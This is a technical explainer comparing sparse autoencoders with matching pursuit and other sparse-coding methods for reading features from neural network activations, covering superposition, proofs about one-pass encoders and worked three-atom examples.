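# Greedy sparse coding versus learned encoders for extracting features from neural networks

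## Two ways to read features from a network's activations

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token of a text or patch of an image. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute and how, mostly start from activations because the later layers compute from them. The individual numbers rarely mean anything that a person could name, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is an apostrophe" or "this passage cites a court case". They assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and they try to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions of them.

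Sparse autoencoders and matching pursuit both extract features from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns, from many activations, a dictionary of feature directions and an encoder, which is a function that takes an activation and returns the features present and their strengths in a single pass. Matching pursuit replaces the learned encoder with a separate search of the dictionary for each activation: it picks the direction that fits best, subtracts that part, and repeats the search on the remainder. Signal-processing researchers have used matching pursuit since 1993, while SAEs have been a standard tool for language models only since 2023. The choice between them matters in practice because either method may fail to report a feature. Someone who checks a model for signs of deception and doesn't find the relevant feature needs to know whether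 it was absent from the activation or the method missed it.

### Superposition

Language models seldom give each feature its own neuron, meaning its own coordinate of the activation. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. To explain this, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a network represents features as directions that need not line up with the coordinates, and that it represents more features than the space has dimensions. The paper called this superposition, and most later work on SAEs takes this explanation as its starting point.

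A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, but some of those features will interfere with one another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the usual definition, that two feature directions interfere when their dot product is not zero. (The dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results; for vectors of length one, it is the cosine of the angle between them.) Activity along one direction then looks like weaker activity along the other. A network can tolerate this when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out the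 small false signals.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that compresses five features f of unequal importance into two numbers, x = Wf, and is trained to recover them as ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were dense, the trained network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 adds a false 0.31 to each of its neighbours, which the bias b and the ReLU have to remove. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same geometry through the matrix WᵀW, whose off-diagonal entries are the overlaps between features. These entries stay small at low compression and become substantial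 as more features share the space.

It is less certain how far this carries over to large networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) states the hypothesis as conditions that could in principle be checked. An activation must be a weighted sum of directions from a set far larger than the number of dimensions, any two of those directions may overlap by no more than a small ε, and only a few may be active at once. The same paper collects findings that do not fit the hypothesis. Days of the week seem to take up more than one dimension, and a network trained on a simple copying task developed "onion-like" representations that no linear readout recovers. SAEs and matching pursuit both describe an activation as a weighted sum of directions, so they would at best split such a feature into several directions that somebody has to group afterwards.

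### One problem in two parts

Write x for an activation of m numbers, and D for the dictionary, a matrix whose p columns are the learned directions, or atoms, each scaled to length one. The task is to find a code z, with one coefficient per atom, such that

x ≈ Dz, with only a few coefficients of z different from zero.

The atoms with non-zero coefficients form the support of the code, and their number is its L0. When p is larger than m and the atoms span the space, infinitely many codes rebuild x perfectly, and nearly all of them use far more atoms than they need. Requiring sparsity singles out a plausible one. The theory of compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows that under suitable conditions on D, a sufficiently sparse code can be fully recovered from x even though x has fewer numbers than z.

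Even when a sparse code can be recovered, computing it may be hard. The natural formulation minimises the squared error ‖x − Dz‖² with at most k non-zero coefficients. Solving this exactly may require comparing a vast number of possible supports. *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994) states that computing the best expansion in a redundant dictionary is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. All the methods below are therefore approximations. SAEs usually also require non-negative coefficients, so a feature can be present or absent but not present to a negative degree. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that a fair comparison has to impose the same condition on any search that replaces the encoder.

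So far we have assumed that the dictionary D is given. In practice, we have to learn D from a large collection of activations as well as infer z for each activation with D held fixed. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) builds its experiments around this separation, which clears up much of the confusion about SAEs. A code can be bad because the inference was poor or because the dictionary lacks the right atom. The first problem calls for a better encoder, while the second calls for new training, since no search over the old dictionary can find an atom it doesn't contain.

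The dictionary and the inference method are hard to separate during training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the dictionary determines which explanations of an activation are available, and how the inferred codes shape every update to the dictionary. Replacing a trained SAE's encoder with a search tests only inference, and does so on atoms that were adapted to the old encoder. Training two complete systems from scratch lets each learn its own dictionary, but a difference in results could then come from either the dictionary or the inference method.

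The two-part scheme goes back to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who in 1996 published *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* in the journal *Nature*. They fitted a dictionary to small patches of photographs, and the atoms came out as localised, oriented edges, much like the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. The usual objective in this tradition replaces the hard limit on L0 with a penalty on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients:

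minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, summed over all activations.

Training alternates between finding the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser code.

### The learned encoder

An SAE avoids solving for z anew each time. It computes

z = σ(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

where E is the encoder matrix, with one row for each latent (a coordinate of the code, paired with one atom); b holds one bias per latent; c is an offset; x̂ is the reconstruction; and σ is a function that sets most of the scores to zero. Before σ acts, the score of a latent is a dot product of the activation with one fixed row of E, plus a constant. Training adjusts E, D and the biases by gradient descent to make ‖x − x̂‖² small, usually together with a sparsity penalty. Afterwards a new activation costs one multiplication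 by E. Statisticians call this amortized inference, since the cost of searching goes into training once and is then spread over every later use. What it may lose against the best sparse code for the same input is the amortization gap, the subject of the next section.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) presented an early version for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studying two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They tied the two matrices, making E the transpose of D, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as, or close to, the one that defines it. Later SAEs mostly let the matrices differ. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) still initialized E as the transpose of D because this helped to prevent dead latents, which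 are latents that stop firing. Up to 90% of their latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% with countermeasures in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from GPT-4.

The variants differ mainly in σ and in the training loss:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero and trains with an L1 penalty, which favours sparse codes but also shrinks the coefficients that remain.
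- A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores for each activation and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n activations during training and switches to a single fixed threshold afterwards, so that a simple input can use one latent and a complicated one more than eighty.
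- A JumpReLU SAE gives every latent its own learned threshold, passes scores above it unchanged, and trains with a penalty on L0 itself; it comes from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*.
- A Matryoshka SAE requires the first few latents to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger set containing them, and so on up to the full dictionary, a design with which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, meant to stop specific latents from taking over the work of general ones (feature absorption).

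The JumpReLU threshold reduces errors caused by interference. Because of interference, a latent's score can be high when its feature is present and low, but still above zero, when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets the low scores through as false positives. A more negative bias would remove them, but it would also subtract the same amount from every true score, so the SAE would underestimate the feature whenever it occurred. A threshold removes the low scores without changing the high ones, because it affects only whether a latent fires and not the estimate of how strongly.

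ReLU, JumpReLU and (after training) BatchTopK encoders compute each latent's value from its own score alone, while TopK encoders also compare scores across latents. All four compute every score from the same activation x, so a latent's score does not change when another latent has already accounted for part of x.

Learned encoders are faster than greedy sparse coding, and there is also an argument in principle for using them. A network's next layer reads an activation through a linear map and a nonlinearity, much as an SAE encoder does, so the network perhaps cannot use a feature that only an iterative search could recover. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* takes this argument from earlier SAE work and leaves open whether it is right. The argument is not obviously right, because a deep network has many more layers after the one under study, and together they could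 do something resembling a search. Even a single layer can combine the outputs of many neurons, whereas an SAE latent has only one projection and a cut-off.

### Matching pursuit and its greedy relatives

Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published matching pursuit in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (1993) as a way to break signals into short waveforms from a large redundant collection. The algorithm tracks a residual r, which is what remains of x after subtracting the contributions of the atoms chosen so far.

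1. Set r = x and every coefficient to zero.
2. Take the dot product of r with every atom, and choose the atom d for which it is largest in absolute value.
3. Add this dot product to the coefficient of d, and subtract the same multiple of d from r.
4. Stop if the number of atoms has reached a limit or r has become small enough. Otherwise return to step 2.

The algorithm is greedy because it makes the best choice at each step without accounting for what would be best over several steps. Davis, Mallat and Zhang described its result as a suboptimal expansion.

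After matching pursuit chooses an atom d, the new residual is r − (d·r)d. Since d has length one, the dot product of the new residual with d is d·r − d·r = 0, so the new residual is orthogonal (at right angles) to d. By Pythagoras, its squared length is ‖r‖² − (d·r)², so the error never grows. But the residual is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the latest atom. If the next atom overlaps with an earlier one, subtracting it puts a little of the earlier direction back into the residual, and matching pursuit may later have to choose the earlier atom again. That atom's coefficient is then the sum of the two contributions, and the number of steps is only an upper limit on L0.

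Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad fixed this defect, also in 1993, in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*. Their method chooses atoms by the same rule, but after each choice it refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far by least squares. This makes the residual orthogonal to all of them, so no atom is chosen twice. After k steps, the code is the best that those k atoms allow, though another set of k atoms might do better. Refitting requires solving a small system of linear equations at every step, which is awkward on the hardware that runs neural networks.

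Gradient pursuit, which Thomas Blumensath and Mike Davies described in 2008, is a compromise between accuracy and speed. It moves the coefficients of the chosen atoms one step along the gradient of the squared error instead of solving the least-squares problem exactly, so it needs only matrix multiplications. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses it for this reason, discarding a trained SAE's encoder and running gradient pursuit with the decoder as the dictionary. Each run can then use a different target L0 without retraining the SAE.

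Training can also include the search itself. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) train the MP-SAE, an autoencoder whose encoder runs a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps on its own dictionary. It has no matrix E, and gradient descent improves D through all the steps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe it as a TopK SAE that selects its latents in series rather than in parallel. Unlike the classical algorithm, the MP-SAE picks the atom with the largest *signed* dot product, so it won't pick an atom with a negative score while any positive score remains. This difference matters in the example below.

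The serial search performs a form of what statisticians call explaining away. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the term with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler might have caused. A wet roof is not direct evidence about the sprinkler, but it supports rain, and once rain accounts for the lawn, the sprinkler becomes less likely. Matching pursuit does this by subtraction. When it subtracts the true atom's contribution from the residual, an atom that scored well only because it overlaps with the true one loses its score. This works as intended if the search picks the true atom first. Each step compares the residual with the whole dictionary, so a search of 40 steps takes roughly 40 times as much computation as one SAE encoder pass.

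### Iterative methods that are not greedy

A second tradition also works afresh on each input but never commits to one atom at a time. ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, solves the L1 problem above with D fixed. Starting from z = 0, it repeats the update

z ← S(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz)).

Here x − Dz is the current residual, Dᵀ projects it onto all atoms at once, and η is a small step size. The function S moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. All coefficients change together, and the coefficient of an atom that looked useful early on can return to zero later, which happens in plain matching pursuit only by accident. FISTA, which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, adds momentum by starting each update from a point extrapolated from the last two codes, and it needs far fewer updates to reach the same accuracy.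 Both algorithms are iterative, but neither is greedy. Papers on SAEs often group FISTA and matching pursuit together as "inference-time optimisation", but a result for one does not necessarily hold for the other.

The encoder of a ReLU SAE with tied matrices computes, up to scale, the first step of ISTA. If ISTA starts at zero and allows only nonnegative coefficients, its first update scales Dᵀx, subtracts a constant, and applies a ReLU. Later ISTA steps adjust each atom's score in response to the others, which the one-pass encoder does not do.

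Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun used the resemblance in their 2010 paper *Learning fast approximations of sparse coding*. Their LISTA (for "learned ISTA") runs a small, fixed number of updates, with the matrices and thresholds trained so that the output comes close to the codes a full optimisation would give. LISTA is amortized, like an SAE encoder, but it has several layers, and later layers can correct earlier ones. The MP-SAE likewise unrolls matching pursuit into a network. BeFOND, the method that Vafaii and colleagues propose, keeps per-input inference. Like FISTA, it updates all latents together rather than greedily, repeatedly adjusting the estimated probability that each one is active.

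### An example with three atoms

The differences can be worked out by hand with a dictionary of three atoms in three dimensions: e1 = (1, 0, 0), e2 = (0, 1, 0) and d3 = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529). The third atom has length one, up to rounding, and overlaps with each of the others by 0.6. This is a large overlap compared with the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where a feature's overlap with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

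A formula from Vafaii and colleagues says what to expect from a tied encoder, whose score for atom i is the dot product dᵢ·x:

dᵢ·x = zᵢ + Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ) zⱼ, where the sum runs over all other atoms j.

An atom's score is its own coefficient plus interference from every other active atom. If the activation is x = d3, the correct code, in the order e1, e2, d3, is (0, 0, 1), but the scores are 0.6, 0.6 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, all three latents fire, two of them falsely. Matching pursuit selects d3, which has the highest score, and subtracts it from x. The residual is then zero, so the algorithm stops.

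This first failure is not a deep one. A threshold of 0.7 would cure it, and so would TopK with k = 1. (A ReLU with a bias of −0.7 would also silence e1 and e2, but it would report d3 at 0.3 instead of 1, the shrinkage that JumpReLU avoids.)

Now let x = e1 + e2, with the correct code (1, 1, 0). The scores are 1, 1 and 1.2. The absent atom, d3, has the highest score because each of the two present atoms contributes 0.6 to it. No threshold can fix this, because d3 scores only 1 when it is the only atom present, so any threshold low enough to detect it then would also admit it here. Matching pursuit fails as well. Its first step ranks atoms by the same scores as a tied encoder, so it selects d3, with coefficient 1.2, and leaves the residual (0.28, 0.28, −0.635). The next two steps select e1 and e2 at 0.28 each. The resulting code, (0.28, 0.28, 1.2), accounts for 80% of the squared length of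 x, mostly through d3, which is not present in x.

The remaining residual, (0, 0, −0.635), has dot products of 0, 0 and −0.34 with the atoms. The MP-SAE rule selects the largest signed value, and since none is above zero, it can make no further progress. The classical rule selects the largest absolute value, so it takes d3 again with a negative sign, which lowers d3's coefficient to 0.86. Further steps bring the code closer to the correct one, but d3's coefficient never reaches exactly zero. Orthogonal matching pursuit also starts with d3, since its selection rule is the same. After two steps it has roughly 0.94 of d3 and 0.44 of one coordinate atom. After the third, its refit finds the exact solution and d3's coefficient drops to zero. With a budget of two atoms, which is all the true code needs, it would have stopped at a wrong answer.

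The L1 penalty does better but isn't perfect. With λ = 0.1, ISTA or FISTA would reach a minimum at about (0.93, 0.93, 0.04). The coefficients of the two true atoms are slightly too small, and d3 has a small false coefficient that vanishes only as λ goes to zero.

| Method | Code when x = d3 | Code when x = e1 + e2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Tied one-pass encoder, threshold 0.5 | (0.6, 0.6, 1) | (1, 1, 1.2) |
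| Matching pursuit, at most three steps | (0, 0, 1) | (0.28, 0.28, 1.2) |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, at most two steps | (0, 0, 1) | (0.44, 0, 0.94) |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, at most three steps | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| L1 minimum (ISTA, FISTA), λ = 0.1 | (0, 0, 0.95) | (0.93, 0.93, 0.04) |
| Untied linear encoder, E = inverse of D | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

(The two-step code of orthogonal matching pursuit breaks a tie between e1 and e2 in favour of e1.)

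The last row of the table shows that a one-pass encoder can recover every code in this example without any search if E is the inverse of D rather than its transpose. The row for e1 is then (1, 0, −1.134), which subtracts exactly as much as d3 would contribute. In this case, the direction that best detects a feature differs from the direction that defines it. This works only because the example has three atoms in three dimensions, so it has interference but not superposition in the strict sense. With a fourth atom, D would have no inverse. A linear map from three numbers to four cannot return every possible code, so the encoder would also have to rely on sparsity and σ.

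### How the comparisons keep score

Variance explained measures reconstruction. It is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance of the activations, so 1 means a perfect reconstruction and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average activation. It takes little computation and doesn't require knowing the true features, but this also means it can be high when the extracted features are wrong. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could dedicate an atom to every possible activation, reconstructing everything perfectly but revealing no structure. In the example above, matching pursuit captured 80% of the squared length with mostly the wrong atom.

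The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well a method recovers known features, so in practice it is used on artificial data. It matches true features one-to-one with learned ones to maximize total similarity, then averages the similarity over the pairs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso apply it to directions, using the absolute cosine between atoms and true features. O'Neill and colleagues compute it as a correlation for both dictionaries and codes. A dictionary can score high while the codes inferred from it score low, in which case inference is at fault.

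F1 measures how well a latent detects its best-matching true feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. If the two activations in the example were equally common, the tied encoder's latent for d3 would fire on both, giving it a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67.

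Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers usually evaluate a dictionary by sparse probing instead. They pick a concept with labelled examples, such as the sentiment of a review, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from only one latent or a handful. Gao and colleagues did this with single latents on 61 classification datasets. Vafaii and colleagues used the SAEBench test suite and averaged over 113 tasks, with one latent and with five. A high score with one latent means that the dictionary has a single latent close to the concept. A low score is harder to interpret, because the network itself may not represent the concept as a single feature, and a dictionary of other features would score lower even if they were the ones the network uses.

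## What can be proved about one-pass encoders and greedy selection

Researchers have proved that a one-pass encoder must make some errors once a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They have also proved conditions under which a greedy search finds the right atoms. All these proofs assume a correct dictionary.

### The amortization gap

Fix a dictionary D, and let L(x, z) be the loss of a code z on an activation x, where a lower loss means a better trade between reconstruction error and sparsity. (The L1 objective from the previous section is one choice of L.) The amortization gap of an encoder f is

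gap(f) = E[ L(x, f(x)) − min L(x, z) ],

where the minimum runs over all codes z and E is the average over activations. The gap can't be negative, and it is zero only if the encoder returns a best code on essentially every activation. Matching pursuit can miss the minimum too, though its shortfall comes from greed and not from amortization.

A gap between an encoder's code and the best code can have two causes. Training may not have found the best weights, or the encoder may be unable to compute the best code even with the best weights, because it is only a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. The theorems concern the second cause, which more data or longer training would not remove.

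### A proof by counting dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues proved that under superposition, a one-pass encoder falls short of optimal sparse coding even with the best weights. They assume that at most k of p features are active on any input, with k at least 2, and that any combination of up to k features can occur, at any strengths. The network adds up the directions of the active features, without noise, in m dimensions, where m is smaller than p but at least k log(p/k).

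They also assume that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain it, this means that for some constant δ below 1

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k non-zero coefficients. The limit is 2k because two codes with k active features each can differ in 2k places. If both codes produced the same activation, D would map their difference to zero, which the left-hand inequality rules out. Each activation therefore has exactly one code with at most k active features, and compressed sensing supplies algorithms that find it. An encoder without a gap would have to return that code every time.

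The theorem is that no ReLU encoder can. The proof uses the p × p matrix G = ED, whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the score of latent i when feature j is active alone at strength 1.

1. Every score passes through the m-dimensional activation, so G has rank at most m. (The rank is the number of linearly independent rows.)
2. When feature j is active alone at strength 1, latent j must output 1, so Gⱼⱼ = 1. All other latents must output 0, so their scores Gᵢⱼ must be zero or negative.
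3. When features i and j are both active at strength 1, the scores add up, and latent i has the score 1 + Gᵢⱼ. It must still output 1, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
4. G is therefore the identity matrix, which has rank p. But p is larger than m, so this contradicts step 1.

The third step needs two features to occur at once, which is why the theorem requires k ≥ 2. If features always occurred alone, negative scores would do no harm, because the ReLU would remove them.

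O'Neill and colleagues state the theorem for features whose strengths can be positive or negative, and they require recovery up to sign. That version holds simply because a ReLU latent that outputs 1 for a feature at strength 1 outputs 0 for that feature at strength −1. The argument above uses only non-negative strengths, the case SAEs are meant to handle.

O'Neill and colleagues prove the theorem for encoders without a bias and add that it extends to encoders with one. The extension holds because, if feature i occurs alone at strengths 1 and 2, latent i must output 1 and 2, which forces its bias to be zero. The theorem also covers JumpReLU and TopK, because they pass on the score of a firing latent unchanged, which is all the third step needs.

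The conclusion is weaker than it may sound, since an encoder that reported 0.99 for a feature of strength 1 would count as a failure. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't contradict earlier, more hopeful ones. Rangamani and colleagues, in *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2018), and Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, in *On the Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Autoencoders* (2019), proved that one-layer autoencoders can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues note that these results assume encoder weights that start close to the true dictionary and codes that come from a known random distribution. Under those assumptions, the results establish approximate recovery, or recovery with high probability. An encoder can be nearly right on nearly all codes without being exactly right on every one. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods with several rounds, such as LISTA.

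### Three atoms in a plane

The smallest example has three atoms in two dimensions. Let d1, d2 and d3 be unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5 and the three sum to zero. Suppose at most two features are active and strengths are never negative.

Each activation then has exactly one valid code. Adding the same number to all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged, because the atoms sum to zero, and every code that rebuilds the activation arises in this way. Only one of these codes has zero as its smallest coefficient. (Non-negativity does the work of restricted isometry here. With negative strengths allowed, d1 + d2 and −d3 would be two codes for the same activation.)

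To detect feature 1 when it is active alone, a ReLU latent with weights w needs w·d1 = 1. The inputs that pair feature 1 with feature 2 or feature 3 then require w·d2 = 0 and w·d3 = 0, as in the third step of the proof. But d1 + d2 + d3 = 0, so the three dot products must sum to 0, not 1, and no such w exists.

A tied encoder, with w = d1, recovers the code exactly when features occur alone, because the absent features score −0.5 and the ReLU sets them to zero. It fails when two features occur together. For the code (1, 3, 0), the activation is d1 + 3d2 and the scores are −0.5, 2.5 and −2. The encoder outputs (0, 2.5, 0), missing feature 1 and understating feature 2. Neither a higher bias nor any other function of latent 1's score would fix this, because latent 1 also scores −0.5 on the code (0, 1, 0), where feature 1 is absent.

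Orthogonal matching pursuit recovers the code if it selects the atom with the largest signed score, as the MP-SAE does. It first selects atom 2, whose score is 2.5, which leaves a residual with scores of 0.75, 0 and −0.75. It then selects atom 1 and refits both coefficients, which gives exactly (1, 3, 0). Plain matching pursuit selects the same two atoms, and its coefficients approach 1 and 3 over further steps. Under the classical rule, which ignores signs, atoms 1 and 3 would tie at the second step, and the algorithm might select atom 3 with a negative coefficient.

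This example doesn't strictly require a search. The formula zᵢ = ⅔(sᵢ − s_min), where sᵢ is the tied score of atom i and s_min is the lowest of the three scores, always gives the right code. For the scores −0.5, 2.5 and −2, it gives 1, 3 and 0. Subtracting the lowest score from all three compares the latents with one another, which the ReLU encoder doesn't do.

### How close a one-pass encoder can come

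G cannot be the identity matrix, but being close to it might be enough in practice. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how many dimensions that takes. The paper separates two claims that researchers often merge. A network *represents* features linearly if its activation is a weighted sum of their directions. The features are also linearly *accessible* if one fixed dot product per feature recovers its strength to within a tolerance ε.

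Linear representation alone requires relatively few dimensions. Classical results in compressed sensing show that a number proportional to k log(p/k) is enough to recover every code with k active features, provided the decoder may be nonlinear. The decoder in that theorem finds the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that rebuild the activation, rather than selecting features greedily. Linear accessibility requires a number of dimensions that grows roughly as the square of k. Garg and colleagues proved that k² log p dimensions suffice, up to a constant that depends on ε, and that about (k²/log k) · log(p/k) are necessary.

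The k² factor comes from the worst case, where all k active features shift a latent's score in the same direction. To keep the total shift within ε, each feature may contribute at most ε/k. Keeping all overlaps between p random directions below μ takes about log(p)/μ² dimensions, so setting μ = ε/k gives about k² log(p)/ε² dimensions.

That argument shows only that k² is enough. Proving that it is necessary is harder, because the proof must rule out every better arrangement, including ones in which the encoder directions differ from the dictionary. Garg and colleagues start from Noga Alon's theorem that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair with interference above ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about how many edges a graph must have, then shows that at least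 2k features interfere that strongly with some latent. At least k of these shift the latent's value in the same direction, so when they are active together, its error exceeds ε.

For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery would need about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096, between the two. These estimates set the unknown constants in both formulas to 1, but the constants can be large. If its constants are kept and the tolerance is 0.5, the random construction of Garg and colleagues would need about 2.2 million dimensions. The safe conclusion is that the required number of dimensions grows much faster with k, the number of active features, when the readout is linear.

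An SAE encoder isn't quite linear, since it has a bias and an activation function. But for features that are either present or absent, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any readout that applies a cut-off to a linear score. This covers ReLU and JumpReLU latents, which fire exactly when their score passes a fixed cut-off. It also answers part of the objection to the rank proof, because here the encoder fails to identify which features are active, not just their exact strengths. The argument doesn't cover TopK, whose cut-off changes from one input to the next.

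These bounds still demand success on every possible combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, drops that demand. He fixes one combination, draws the feature directions at random, and asks how often a tied linear readout errs by more than ε. Without noise, and with strengths of at most 1, the chance of any such error stays below δ if

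m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2p/δ).

The number of dimensions required now grows linearly with k rather than with k², because the contributions of many random directions partly cancel. For a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions when 100 features are active and about 3,100 when 20 are. A model with 4,096 dimensions would therefore have enough for 20 active features but not for 100, and nobody knows how many are active per token.

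Weak features require far more dimensions. To separate a feature of strength 0.1 from an absent one, the tolerance has to fall to about 0.05, which multiplies the number of dimensions in the formula by a hundred. The assumption of random directions is also doubtful for trained networks. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they tend to occur together. Their overlap helps a linear readout on familiar text but could cause errors on "Christmas in July".

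### Explaining away

With noise, an activation no longer determines which features are active, so the best an encoder can do is give the correct probability that each feature is active. Vafaii and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder generally can't do this. In their model, each feature is present or absent independently of the others, and the activation is the sum of the present atoms plus Gaussian noise. If some other atom is neither orthogonal nor parallel to atom i, then no choice of weights w, bias b and function f, whether ReLU or any other, makes f(w·x + b) equal the probability that feature i is present given x, for every x.

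For two atoms the proof takes a few lines. Let a₂ be the log-odds that feature 2 is present on the assumption that feature 1 is absent, and let s be the logistic function, which turns log-odds into probabilities. The direction in which the evidence for feature 1 rises fastest is

d₁ + [s(a₂ − d₁·d₂) − s(a₂)] d₂.

A function of w·x alone can vary only along w, wherever x is, so it cannot reproduce the effect of the bracket, which changes with x. Where feature 2 is clearly present or clearly absent, the bracket is close to zero and only d₁ matters. Where feature 2 is in doubt and the atoms overlap positively, the bracket is negative, and evidence along d₂ partly counts against feature 1.

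The wet-lawn example from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Vafaii and colleagues give rain and the sprinkler a prior probability of 10% each. When the lawn is wet and the roof reading is halfway between wet and dry, the correct probability for the sprinkler is 29%. It falls to 3% when the roof is wet. The best single-projection encoder they could fit gives 14% and 6%. Training can give the roof a negative weight, so the encoder lowers the sprinkler's probability when the roof is wet. But that weight is the same for every input, so the encoder underestimates the probability in the first case and overestimates it in the second.

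The proposition covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that use a fixed threshold after training. It does not cover TopK SAEs, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on the scores of all the others. In the example with three atoms in the plane, the tied encoder's scores always have the same order as the true coefficients, so keeping the two highest scores, without a ReLU, would find the right support whenever exactly two features were active. The values would still be wrong, and if only one feature were active, the second latent kept would be a false positive.

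Even though an encoder can't be perfect, a search with limited compute might not beat it. Vafaii and colleagues prove that their iterative method, BeFOND, gives better probabilities on average than any single-projection encoder after enough iterations, provided the overlaps are weak relative to the noise. For atoms of equal length, a length below two standard deviations of the noise is sufficient. With stronger features, the method may settle on one of several competing explanations, and the proof no longer applies. The result also doesn't cover matching pursuit, which does not compute probabilities.

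### When greedy selection finds the right atoms

The residual in matching pursuit never grows, for the reason given in the previous section. Costa and colleagues add that in the limit it shrinks to the part of the activation that no combination of atoms can express, which is zero if the atoms span the space. This limit holds for the classical rule, but the signed rule can stall earlier, as in the example with e1, e2 and d3.

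Joel Tropp, in *Greed Is Good* (2004), gave the best-known condition under which greedy selection finds the right atoms. Let μ be the coherence of the dictionary, the largest absolute dot product between any two different atoms. Orthogonal matching pursuit recovers every code with k active features, in k steps, if

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

This follows from a short calculation. Suppose the residual is a combination of the k true atoms, and the largest coefficient has size a. The atom with that coefficient scores at least a − (k − 1)μa, even if all the other true atoms lower its score. An absent atom scores at most kμa, even if all the true atoms raise its score. Greedy selection therefore picks a true atom whenever 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which is Tropp's condition. After the subtraction, the residual is still a combination of true atoms, so the same reasoning applies to the next step.

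The same arithmetic applies to a tied encoder that keeps the k highest scores. This encoder has to rank the weakest active feature above every absent one in a single pass, so the condition becomes μ < (z_min/z_max)/(2k − 1), where z_min and z_max are the smallest and largest strengths among the active features. This is stricter than the condition for greedy selection unless all the strengths are equal, in which case the two conditions are identical and the guarantee gives greedy selection no advantage.

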